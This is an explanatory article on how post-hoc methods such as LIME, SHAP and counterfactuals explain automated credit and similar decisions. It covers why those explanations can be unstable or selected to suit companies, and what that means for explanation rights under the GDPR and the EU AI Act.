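# Unstable and manipulable explanations as a problem for legal rights to explanation

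## How automated decisions are explained and which laws require it

A right to explanation legally entitles a person to learn why an automated system made a decision about them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the EU AI Act each contain such a right, as do laws on particular sectors such as consumer credit. The decisions are often everyday ones. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), lists decisions about access to credit, insurance, jobs, housing and digital services. It argues that without an explanation people cannot detect an error or discrimination, or challenge an unfair result.

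In a typical case, a bank customer applies for a loan, is automatically refused and asks why. The bank has the customer's data, the score its model computed from them and the pass mark, but to give a reason, it must run another computation that turns the score into a statement such as "your income was too low". The result depends on how the bank's staff set up that computation.

Suppose a bank's model gives one point for every £1,000 of yearly income, deducts ten points for every missed payment and approves anyone with at least 25 points. A customer who earns £30,000 and has missed two payments scores 30 − 20 = 10 and is refused. Even though the whole model is visible, it does not show whether the income or the missed payments were the main reason for the refusal.

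### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

The scorecard is an interpretable model, meaning it is simple enough for its own workings to serve as the explanation. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, gives the example of a decision tree for credit scoring, a chain of questions about things such as income and credit history that a bank employee can follow from the application to the outcome. There is no general test for when a model is simple enough. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says this depends on the field where the model is used. For data in tables, she often looks for few inputs, because people can handle only about seven items at once.

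Many models are too complex for a person to understand directly. Even the small neural network in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), trained on only three facts about each law student, had 941 adjustable weights. Other models may be simple enough to understand, but the companies that own them keep them secret. Rudin counts both kinds as black boxes. The usual way to explain a black box's decision is a post-hoc explanation, which is computed after the decision, usually with a separate method. Most of these methods explain one decision at a time by running the model on chosen inputs and examining its outputs.

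Explanations of automated decisions come mainly in two forms. A feature attribution gives each input, such as income, a number for how much it contributed to the result. LIME and SHAP are widely used methods for computing these numbers. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the person's data that would have changed the decision.

### How LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods work

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) rests on the idea that even a complicated model behaves roughly like a simple linear formula among cases that closely resemble one another. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate artificial variants of the case at hand (5,000 in one of their examples), obtain the model's answer for each, and fit a linear model to those answers in which near variants count for more than distant ones:

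$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

In this formula, x is the applicant, f is the bank's model, z is an artificial variant of the applicant, and z′ is a simplified description of z. D measures distance, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The coefficients of the simple model g are the explanation, and Ω penalises g's complexity, for example by limiting it to K inputs.

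LIME draws its artificial variants at random, so a second run can return different coefficients. The coefficients also depend on the number of variants, the distance measure, the width of the neighbourhood and K, all of which the analyst chooses. For example, if a model's score rises with income up to £35,000 and is flat above that, a narrow neighbourhood around someone on £30,000 contains only the rising part, and LIME gives income a large weight. A wider neighbourhood includes some of the flat part, which reduces the weight. Ribeiro and colleagues considered their method fairly robust to sampling noise because it weights the variants by proximity. Three years later, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

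SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the players and the model's output as the winnings. One adds the inputs one after another, notes how far the expected output moves when income comes in, and averages that movement over every possible order:

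$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

F is the set of all inputs, S any group of them that leaves out input i, and v(S) the output to expect when only the inputs in S are known. Most models cannot run with blanks in the form, so the software fills the blanks from reference data, the population with which the method compares the person, and takes the average:

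$$v(S)\approx\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}f\bigl(x_S,\;r^{(j)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

Here the applicant keeps their own values for the inputs in S and takes all the others from person j of the m people in the reference data. This shortcut assumes that the inputs are independent. When they are not, it can create very unlikely applicants, such as someone with a very low income and a very large mortgage. The number of groups S also doubles with each added input and exceeds a million with twenty, so programs often sample instead of computing every term.

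Lundberg and Lee proved that only one division has three attractive properties: the shares add up to the model's output, a missing input gets no share, and an input's share never falls when its contribution grows. But this division is unique only after someone has defined v(S), and the theorem does not determine which reference data to use. On the scorecard, each share is the points per unit multiplied by the customer's distance from the reference average, so it is easy to calculate how the shares differ between two plausible reference populations.

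| Reference data | Average score | Share of income | Share of missed payments | Customer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (average income £34,000, 0.5 missed payments) | 29 | −4 | −15 | 10 |
| Accepted customers (average income £60,000, 0.2 missed payments) | 58 | −30 | −18 | 10 |

Compared with all applicants, the customer failed mainly because of the missed payments, but compared with accepted customers, they failed mainly because of income. Neither row contains sampling error.

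Counterfactual explanations avoid dividing the result into shares. Wachter and colleagues illustrate them with a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000. To find such a statement, they keep the model fixed and search for the changed case x′ that lies nearest to the real one and gets the wanted answer y′:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x'),\qquad d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

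The program raises λ step by step until the model's answer is close enough to y′. The distance d is calculated by dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how widely it varies in a population, and adding up the results. This formula favours explanations that alter few inputs, which are easier to read.

On the scorecard, at least three changes would have led to approval: an income of £45,000, no missed payments, or an income of £35,000 with one missed payment. The nearest one also depends on the population. If the MAD is 1 for missed payments and £20,000 for income, the distances are 0.75, 2 and 1.25, in that order, and the bank tells the customer to earn more. If incomes vary less and their MAD is £4,000, the distances are 3.75, 2 and 2.25, and the bank tells the customer about the missed payments, which the customer may have no way to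 undo.

Wachter and colleagues showed the same dependence on the distance measure in their network for predicting law students' grades. For one student with a predicted grade slightly above average, they asked what would have made the prediction exactly average. With a plain squared distance, the answer was a fall in earlier grades from 3.1 to 1.5 and a tiny change in the entrance exam score, while with the weighted distance it was only a lower exam score, 34 instead of 39. The search also starts from random points, so it can produce different counterfactuals for the same person. Wachter and colleagues see this as a benefit, since several different routes to approval may serve a person better than one. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found more than 100 counterfactuals for each individual in a German credit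 dataset.

### Faithful, stable and understandable

Debates about these methods often confuse three properties. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the system reached the decision. It is stable if it stays the same when someone reruns the method or makes reasonable changes to its settings. It is understandable if the person who receives it can follow it. A printout of the 941 weights in the law-student network would be faithful and stable, but not understandable to any student.

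In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn above all against mistaking a convincing explanation for a faithful one. They imagine a system that explains a model's answer by highlighting parts of a text. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. The highlighting helps people tell good answers from bad, although it does not reflect how the model works. Readers also cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need one. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when a judge relies on it to assess a defendant's risk of reoffending.

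Researchers disagree about how faithful a post-hoc explanation can be. Rudin argues that it must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model completely would equal the model and make the black box unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model in nine cases out of ten, one person in ten gets a false account, and nobody can tell which people those are. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that every approximation loses information, but they argue that researchers should measure faithfulness by degrees and ask for which models and kinds of case it is good enough. They would put interpretable models through the same tests. Researchers had called attention mechanisms, a component of language models, inherently interpretable before experiments cast doubt on the claim. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, still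 treats validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

Rudin's argument applies most strongly to methods that build a stand-in for the model, such as LIME. A counterfactual is easier to verify, since anyone who can query the model can enter the changed data and see whether the answer changes. But it shows only part of how the model decides. In the law-student data, the counterfactuals changed race for Black students but not for white students, although the same network scored both groups. Wachter and colleagues caution that a counterfactual that doesn't change race is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

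A stable explanation can still be unfaithful to the model, so testing stability, which is much easier, cannot replace testing faithfulness. A bank that prints "insufficient income" on every refusal letter gives a perfectly stable explanation, but it is false for each customer whose income had no bearing on the refusal. Rudin describes a less obvious case, in which a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history but does not use race. Because both inputs are correlated with race in the data, an explanation model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule based only on whether the person is Black. It could return that rule on every run even though the original model never used race. Rudin believes the news organisation ProPublica made a similar mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score in US courts, when it fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that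 COMPAS also depended on race.

An explanation can be unstable and still be correct. Both rows of the scorecard table are correct, each for its own comparison. The customer has a problem when the letter states the answer but leaves out the comparison.

### The legal rights and the setting in which people use them

Under the GDPR, a person subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects can ask the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data, for "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), this means a description of the procedure and principles actually applied. The AI Act, in the consolidated text of the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer, a body that uses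 an AI system in its own activity, bases certain harmful decisions on a high-risk system. High-risk systems include those used for credit scoring and recruitment, and the main rules for them apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Sectoral laws add narrower duties. For example, US law requires lenders to send refused applicants a statement of reasons, called an adverse-action notice.

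Neither of the two EU provisions specifies a method of explanation, so the company that made the decision initially chooses among LIME, SHAP, counterfactuals and their settings. Bordt and colleagues argue that the company's interests then matter a great deal. They distinguish cooperative situations, in which the giver and receiver of an explanation want the same thing, from adversarial ones, in which their interests are opposed. Debugging a model is cooperative, and so is developing a skin-cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. Their standard example of an adversarial situation is a refused loan. The bank knows that the customer may use the explanation to contest the decision, so it has a motive to choose one that gives the customer no grounds for doing so.

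Post-hoc explanation methods were developed largely in cooperative settings. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either topic. A developer who learns this can repair the data, and loses something if the explanation is misleading, whereas a bank may lose nothing by sending a misleading one. Repeated dealings could deter the bank, since people stop trusting someone whose explanations keep proving wrong, but Bordt and colleagues point out that this fails when the exchange happens only once. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) similarly concludes in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025) that post-hoc methods are useful for research and for improving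 models, but that their secure and reliable use in assessments and consumer protection is questionable.

Decision-makers can have mixed incentives when they explain a decision. A bank that hopes to lend to a customer next year has some reason to give accurate advice on how to qualify, but it also has reason to stay vague if the customer suspects discrimination.

There are three views on how the law should respond to unstable and manipulable explanations. Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations cannot serve rights to explanation in adversarial settings, and Douglas would restrict fully automated decisions to interpretable models. Wachter and colleagues argue that people need to understand a decision, have grounds to contest it and know what to change to get a better result. On this second view, the law should require reasons that people can use, not a full account of the model.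 Others believe that testing and fixed procedures can make post-hoc explanations reliable enough, and Bordt and colleagues themselves acknowledge progress in choosing LIME's kernel width in a principled way and in measuring the uncertainty of its explanations.

These positions differ on how much explanations vary when the method, the reference data or the model changes, and on whether companies can steer that variation unnoticed. They also differ on what the law requires of an explanation, and on who could check one and with what access to the system.

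## The view that post-hoc explanations cannot serve these rights

The case that Bordt and colleagues make against post-hoc explanations in adversarial situations draws on law, philosophy and computer science. It rests on four premises:

1. A person who wants to contest a decision, or to get a better one next time, needs a true explanation.
2. A complex model has no single true reason for a decision.
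3. The company can therefore choose among many plausible explanations, and it has an interest in which one the person receives.
4. An examiner with enough access to check the explanation could test the system directly, and would no longer need the explanation.

If all four hold, an explanation that nobody can check is unreliable, and one that somebody can check is superfluous.

### The need for a true explanation

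In EU policy documents, the two main purposes of explanations are to build trust in AI systems and to let people act on what they learn. Bordt and colleagues point out that both purposes require the explanation to be correct. A customer who was refused credit because of missed payments, but was told that their income was too low, may spend a year looking for better-paid work and then be refused again.

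The premise also holds when the parties are cooperating, because a developer who acts on a false explanation fixes the wrong part of the model. But the developer can rerun the model the same day and notice the mistake, while the customer may not discover it until they are refused again.

A true explanation can still be incomplete. On the scorecard, the customer would have qualified for the loan with an income of £45,000, or with no missed payments. Both statements are true, and either is enough for someone who only wants to know how to qualify. But a customer who wants to contest the decision needs to know which fact was wrong or unlawful to use, and a true explanation that cites a different fact does not help.

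### The lack of a single true reason

Bordt and colleagues give two grounds for this premise. First, an explanation method can use only the recorded data. If a model predicts a disease from age and blood pressure, the method may attribute a patient's illness to age when the real cause is smoking, which nobody recorded. Second, even within the recorded data, a complicated function does not determine how much each input contributed. They compare this with clustering, the sorting of data into groups, where nobody can prove that one of two sensible groupings is more correct. Tests can rule out methods whose results do not respond to the model at all, but they cannot show which of the remaining methods is best. Experts with full access to the model would face the same difficulty, and so would a developer and a doctor who trust each other completely.

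The premise is easy to overstate, because some decisions do have a single reason, even in a complex system. If a bank refuses every applicant under 18, a 17-year-old needs no further explanation. Decisions made by simple models do not always have a single reason. The scorecard is fully visible, yet the shares attributed to income and missed payments changed with the reference data. In such cases, the question of which input mattered most has no unique answer, but other questions have definite answers, such as whether an income of £45,000 would have led to approval.

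Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, states the objection more strongly. He argues that people can contest a decision only if they can examine the reasoning and find a specific point to disagree with, and that anyone who challenges a LIME or SHAP result is challenging an approximation built by a different system. The second claim describes LIME well, because LIME fits a separate model. It describes SHAP less well, since exactly computed SHAP values add up to the model's own output, and it does not apply to counterfactuals, which are statements about the model itself.

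### The company's choice and its interest

If a decision has several true explanations, sending only one is a problem because the company can choose which. Bordt and colleagues note that the company controls the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself, and their experiments show that each can change the explanation. On the scorecard, the company can compare the customer with accepted customers instead of all applicants, which makes income replace the missed payments as the main reason without falsifying anything.

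Developers have the same freedom when they debug a model, and it helps them because several explanations reveal more than one does. It becomes a problem when the company gains from a particular answer, so premise 3 as a whole holds only between opponents, and more in some disputes than in others. A lender that expects discrimination lawsuits has a strong interest in which explanation it gives, while a lender whose customers never complain may just run the software with its default settings. Bordt and colleagues show that companies have the means and a motive to choose explanations that favor them, but not how often they do so.

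A regulator could narrow the choice by prescribing the method and the reference data. Bordt and colleagues reply that the explanation would still depend on the exact shape of the model, and that an examiner would struggle to show that the company should have trained a different model of similar accuracy.

### Whether an examiner needs the explanation

An examiner who can only submit cases and receive the decision and explanation for each can check whether the explanations fit the decisions. But the examiner can also use this access to test the decisions directly, for example by checking whether the system accepts equally creditworthy men and women at the same rate. An examiner who can also see the source code and training data can detect tampering with the explanation method. But even then, according to Bordt and colleagues, nobody can establish which of several plausible explanations is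 correct, and the examiner would do better to ignore them and test the system.

This premise fails in cooperative settings. Ribeiro and colleagues had complete access to their newsgroup classifier, and LIME still drew their attention to words such as "Posting", which they might never have thought to test. So access alone does not make explanations unnecessary. An examiner can disregard the company's explanation because the company is an opponent and selected it. Bordt and colleagues accept that the examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods, so an authority could run SHAP itself, with reference data it chose, without contradicting them.

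The premise also applies only to examiners. A refused customer usually cannot submit test cases to the bank's model, so the explanation is not redundant for that person.

### Interpretable models for serious decisions

If lawmakers are unwilling to leave companies any discretion, Bordt and colleagues see no solution except to forbid black boxes and favour interpretable or otherwise constrained models. Rudin recommends interpretable models for high-stakes decisions generally. With such a model, the company could disclose the calculation itself, and a customer or a court could follow it from the data to the score.

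Rudin disputes the usual objection that simple models predict less well and would lead banks to wrongly refuse more people. She calls this trade-off between simplicity and accuracy a myth for data in tables with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results, however, allowed her team to correct the data and improve the predictions significantly. She also reports that a model with three rules, based on age and number of past crimes, predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1% of the COMPAS entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. But she sees no clear way for a company to profit from three transparent rules, and expects that only policy can overcome this obstacle.

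Newer interpretable models are more elaborate. A generalised additive model uses a curve to convert each input, such as income, into points, then adds up the points. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used version that can also include tables for selected pairs of inputs. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

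Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, reached a similar result on 24 real datasets, some about credit risk. He compared EBM with XGBoost and LightGBM, two programs that combine many small decision trees. His main measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a defaulter, above a randomly chosen negative one. LightGBM averaged 0.9094, EBM 0.9080 and XGBoost 0.9079.

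His comparison left out tabular foundation models, the best of which now outperform all three. These are neural networks trained in advance on many tables, so they can make predictions for a new table without being tuned to it. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a continuously updated benchmark of 51 datasets, selected by hand from 1,053. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), such models and highly optimised automated systems filled the top ten by September 2026. *TabAbax* (2026) lists the results for October. The ratings use the Elo system, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss. The expected wins in the table are calculated from these ratings.

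| Method | Type | Elo rating | Expected wins against EBM | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 98% | 4.4% |
| LimiX-2 | Foundation model | 1,948 | 98% | 3.3% |
| LightGBM | Combined trees | 1,411 | 71% | 17.1% |
| XGBoost | Combined trees | 1,359 | 65% | 17.8% |
| EBM | Interpretable | 1,254 | – | 20.6% |
| Linear model | Interpretable | 988 | 18% | 33.8% |

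The gaps in the last column are relative errors, measured against the best of the 99 methods on each dataset. For a yes-or-no prediction, a gap of 20% could mean an AUC of 0.90 where the best method reaches 0.92. Rudin's claim holds up fairly well against combined trees, which beat EBM more often than not but only by a small margin, and less well against the new foundation models. Rudin would object that a fixed dataset leaves out the main benefit of interpretability, which is that it helps people understand and improve the data. Erickson and colleagues also excluded data that change over time, as a lender's data do. A bank can now plausibly argue that an interpretable model is less accurate, but it would have to show the difference on its own applicants.

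Accurate interpretable models can also be hard to read. Krishnamoorthy counted the parts a reviewer would have to inspect and found an average of 2,278 table cells for EBM, compared with 1,674 end points for XGBoost's trees. Rule-based models with about 135 parts had an average AUC of about 0.90. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) considers the curves and tables of models such as EBM too irregular for practitioners to check against what they know about the field. On census data, his simplified model with 15 components reached an AUC of 0.912, compared with 0.928 for an EBM without feature pairs and 0.907 for a linear model. This difficulty mainly affects people who review the whole model, because an individual applicant needs only the cell in each curve or table that applies to their case.

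Another difficulty is model multiplicity, where many models are about equally accurate but work differently. Suppose the bank has a second scorecard that predicts defaults as well as the first but ignores missed payments. It gives one point for every £1,000 of income and three points for each year at the current address, and the pass mark is 45. The customer with a £30,000 income and two missed payments has lived at the same address for two years, so they score 36 and fail again, but for different reasons. Another applicant with the same income and time at their address but no missed payments passes on the first scorecard, with 30 points against a pass mark of 25, and fails on the second. An explanation based on either scorecard would be perfectly faithful, and the bank decides which one to use.

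Accuracy often does not settle that choice. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested seven interpretable methods on 79 classification datasets, where the task is to sort cases into two groups, such as loans to approve or refuse. They found no stable ranking of the methods, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best on it.

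An interpretable model leaves the company less room to manipulate its explanations, because it has to pick one model for all applicants in advance, whereas it could adjust a post-hoc explanation after seeing who complains. A bank could still prefer the scorecard whose reasons sound least objectionable. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had examined them in an adversarial setting.

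Rudin's remedy also works only if a simpler model can do the same task. Leonelli objects that this is no longer possible where institutions use large language models, because "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." He proposes using a Bayesian network, an explicit diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, to reach the conclusion, such as whether someone is eligible for a benefit. Language models would extract the facts from documents beforehand and put the result into words afterwards. He acknowledges that nobody has yet solved how to translate text into the network's variables.

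### Testing systems instead of explaining decisions

Lawmakers who want to permit black boxes could rely on outside examiners instead of explanations. Bordt and colleagues recommend this especially for detecting discrimination, because a company is unlikely to select an explanation that reveals its own discrimination. An examiner can run independent data through the system and compare the acceptance rates of different groups. They do not claim that such tests cover every legal requirement, and they say examiners would need considerable staff and resources even with full access to code and data. They also warn that extensive documentation might again create only an appearance of objectivity.

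The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale made a similar criticism in 2017. In a passage that Bordt and colleagues quote, they warned that the search for a right to explanation could distract from better remedies or even "nurture a new kind of transparency fallacy". Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, describes this fallacy as the appearance of a remedy without substantive protection. Someone may receive a readable letter, feel fairly treated, and still have no better chance of correcting a wrong decision.

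Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, believes that this is happening to the GDPR right. He criticises the Court of Justice's 2025 judgment on automated credit assessment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. On his reading, the judgment excludes information too technical for a layperson, including the mathematical formula, so the controller alone generates and selects the explanation. He concludes that people have a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. The Court's requirement to describe the procedure "actually applied" counts against that conclusion, but his practical objection still holds, because outsiders can hardly check whether a description is accurate without technical information. Metikoš wants the AI Act's separate right to do more, possibly by requiring interpretable models and giving critical outsiders as much access as possible.

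He also notes that a controller who invokes trade secrets can have a supervisory authority or a court review the explanation first. He expects long delays because these bodies are already overwhelmed. This would also limit audits if the same authorities had to carry them out.

### The grounds that one refused person needs

Audits find patterns across many people, but someone who has been refused needs grounds to object to one decision. Mike therefore considers explanations legally necessary, although insufficient without human oversight and auditing. The GDPR gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. As Mike reads *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the main purpose of the right to information about the logic involved is to help people use those rights effectively.

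Suppose the two missed payments on the scorecard belong to someone else with the same name. With a correct record, the customer would have scored 30 and received the loan. If such mix-ups are rare and affect all groups equally, an audit that compares acceptance rates will not reveal them. The customer could spot the error at once, but only after learning that the bank counted two missed payments. But a woman who suspects discrimination needs evidence about many decisions, because her refusal letter does not show how the bank treated men with the same record.

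This reply defeats the proposal to replace individual explanations with audits, but it does not show that a post-hoc explanation chosen by the bank will be good enough. If the letter lists the missed payments, the customer can spot the error. But if the bank uses accepted customers as its reference data and the letter lists only income, the customer will see that the bank recorded their income correctly and may give up. A bank could avoid this by disclosing every input it used and letting applicants resubmit corrected data to see the new score. Applicants could then test their own cases, much as Bordt and colleagues want examiners to test whole systems.

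## The view that the law asks for usable reasons, not a full account of the model

Someone who was refused a loan can correct an error in their file, or work towards qualifying next year, without knowing how much each input contributed to the refusal. Two proposals build on this. Under Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual proposal, companies would tell people what would have changed the decision. Under the justification proposal, which legal scholars mainly support, companies would state which criteria they applied and why the law permits them. Neither proposal relies on ranking the inputs, so it matters less that LIME and SHAP may rank them differently for the same refusal.

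### The legal case for counterfactuals

Wachter and colleagues published their proposal in 2017, before the GDPR took effect, and thought the regulation gave people little help. It mentions an explanation of an individual decision only in recital 71, in the non-binding preamble. The binding articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved", which Wachter and colleagues took to mean a general overview for everyone whose data a company processes. People also have a right to correct inaccurate data, but on this reading the company does not have to tell them which data influenced the decision, so they may have to check tens of thousands of items if the company holds a lot of data.

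A counterfactual narrows that search. If the bank writes that it would have approved the loan at a higher income, the applicant knows to check the income record first. Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual as a change to certain variables with everything else held constant. It describes how the decision depends on the data, not how the world works. In one of their examples, a person trusts someone more for being a Capricorn. Saying that a different star sign would have meant less trust explains the belief correctly, even though star signs have nothing to do with trustworthiness.

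A counterfactual concerns only the real case and the changed one, so anyone who can query the model can check it. It also avoids a weakness of LIME, whose coefficients depend on how wide a neighbourhood its simple model has to cover.

The check works only if the company keeps a copy of the model it used at the time. Wachter and colleagues suggest "auditing APIs", interfaces through which individuals or trusted third parties could request counterfactuals or compute their own. The researchers would make this information available to anyone who asks, including people whose applications succeeded and people whose cases a human helped decide. Since a counterfactual reveals only a few dependencies and nobody else's data, they expect fewer conflicts with trade secrets and privacy than if companies had to disclose their models.

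The Court of Justice has since read the GDPR more generously. In its 2025 judgment on automated credit assessment, it recognised a right to an explanation of the individual decision and said that telling people how different data about them would have changed the result might be enough.

### Explanation as justification

A true counterfactual can still rest on a bad reason, as in the Capricorn example. Hildebrandt (2023), in *Qualification and Quantification in Machine Learning*, separates the cause of a decision from its justification. She imagines a judge who explains a murder conviction by citing a broken marriage, a bad breakfast and weariness with listening to defendants. These may have caused the verdict, but a court of appeal would overturn it unless the judge also had legally valid reasons. She argues that an account of a credit model's inner workings cannot justify refusing a loan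 either. A bank has some discretion over whom it lends to, but must use it within the limits of private law, discrimination law and data protection law.

Technical explanations can still serve as evidence. A person who sues a private company must normally prove their claim. According to Hildebrandt, the GDPR reverses this burden where personal data are involved, so the company must show that it had a legal ground and respected principles such as data minimisation. An explanation of the decision can then help the claimant find evidence of unlawful bias.

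Moerel and Storm, writing on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2018), conclude that companies must be able to show that the correlations in their algorithms can legitimately justify their decisions, whether or not the GDPR contains a right to explanation. They therefore think the dispute over that right misses the point. In their example, a decision is based on the person's membership of a particular ethnic minority. An accurate explanation of this gives the person grounds to contest the decision as discriminatory.

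In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that individuals should have a right to contest AI decisions, in addition to general regulation of AI. They model this right on due process, the principle that people are entitled to a fair procedure. On this view, people should get information about a decision so that they can challenge it. Hildebrandt attributes to Kaminski the test that people should learn enough to contest a decision without taking a course in computer science.

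Kaminski and Urban also distinguish between contestation rules, which fix details such as notice and deadlines in advance, and contestation standards, which someone has to interpret later. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the GDPR contains only a standard. The company is therefore the first to decide how much information is enough.

Hildebrandt wants explanations to cover the system's design, especially its proxies, the measurable things that stand in for what the designers care about. For example, a lender cannot measure reliability directly, so its staff might choose years at the current address as a proxy. No attribution method can reveal why they chose it or whether the choice is fair, but the lender can explain both without one. In *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, Nannini reports an argument by the philosophers Jongepier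 and Keymolen that decisions need the same justification whether a human or a machine makes them.

### Three true counterfactuals for one applicant

Suppose a lender gives one point for every £1,000 of yearly income, deducts one point for every £500 of debt and adds two points for each year at the current address. It approves anyone with at least 30 points. An applicant who earns £30,000, owes £6,000 and has lived at the same address for two years scores 30 − 12 + 4 = 22, eight points too few. The lender would have approved the applicant with £8,000 more income, £4,000 less debt or four more years at the address.

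| What the letter states | Score of the changed case | What the applicant may do | What the applicant may question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "With an income of £38,000, you would have been approved" | 38 − 12 + 4 = 30 | Look for a better-paid job | The recorded income |
| "With debts of £2,000, you would have been approved" | 30 − 4 + 4 = 30 | Repay £4,000 | The recorded debts |
| "With six years at your address, you would have been approved" | 30 − 12 + 12 = 30 | Stay for four more years | Whether time at an address is a fair criterion |

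All three statements are true, and anyone with query access could confirm them. None of them depends on reference data or on whether LIME or SHAP ranks debt above income. But each would lead the applicant to do something different, and a lender that includes only one in its letter chooses which. The letter would also leave out combinations of changes. If the applicant stays put for two years and repays £1,000 each year, the score becomes 30 − 8 + 8 = 30. Real applicants can have many more options than this applicant, since models typically use dozens or hundreds of inputs about each person, as Bordt and colleagues note.

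### The assumptions behind the lender's choice

The usual software picks the counterfactual nearest to the real case, scaling each input by how widely it varies in a population. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that this distance does not reflect how hard a change would be for a particular applicant. One lender's data may equate another year in the same job with $5,000 of income, and a competitor's data with $10,000, whatever the applicant's circumstances. Their example is someone who could get credit with either $5,000 more income or six more months in the job. Waiting is easier if a raise would take six months of gruelling work, but advice to increase income is more useful if the person needs credit now and can move to a better-paid job at once.

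Acting on the advice can also have side effects. Suppose the applicant in the table follows the advice about income and takes a job for £38,000 in another city. Moving resets the time at the address, so the new score is 38 − 12 + 0 = 26, and the lender refuses the loan again. The letter was correct only if everything else stayed the same, and the applicant did not know that time at the address counted. Barocas and colleagues describe the same problem for a model that uses income and length of employment.

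Wachter and colleagues acknowledge such dependencies, but reply that a counterfactual can cover several changes at once, and that requiring companies to build accurate causal models and explain them to laypeople would be extremely demanding. Treating the inputs as independent also makes more sense when a person is checking their file for mistakes, because a typing error in the income field doesn't change the address field.

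The advice also goes out of date when the lender retrains its model. Wachter and colleagues suggest that companies could agree by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. Even if the model stays the same, people can overshoot the stated terms. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so someone who waits too long is rejected again.

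A counterfactual can also be true of the model even if no real borrower's case supports it. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019) proposes testing whether the changed case connects to real examples through an unbroken path of cases that get the same answer. It reports that post-hoc counterfactuals are at risk of failing this test.

Loans also come with different interest rates, so the lender has to choose which offer to base the counterfactual on. Barocas and colleagues warn that the lender may choose the most profitable rate. A borrower who would accept only a cheap loan learns little from a letter about how to qualify for an expensive one.

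A well-meaning lender could choose more useful reasons to give an applicant if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on applicants' privacy to give advice that respects their choices.

### Whether a selected reason supports a challenge

A single counterfactual often cannot both advise an applicant on how to qualify and help them contest the decision. The advice should mention what the applicant can change most easily, but someone contesting the decision may need to hear about the things they cannot change. Barocas and colleagues point out that a counterfactual limited to easy changes might conceal that a decision depended largely on race, and leave the person believing that the outcome was under their control.

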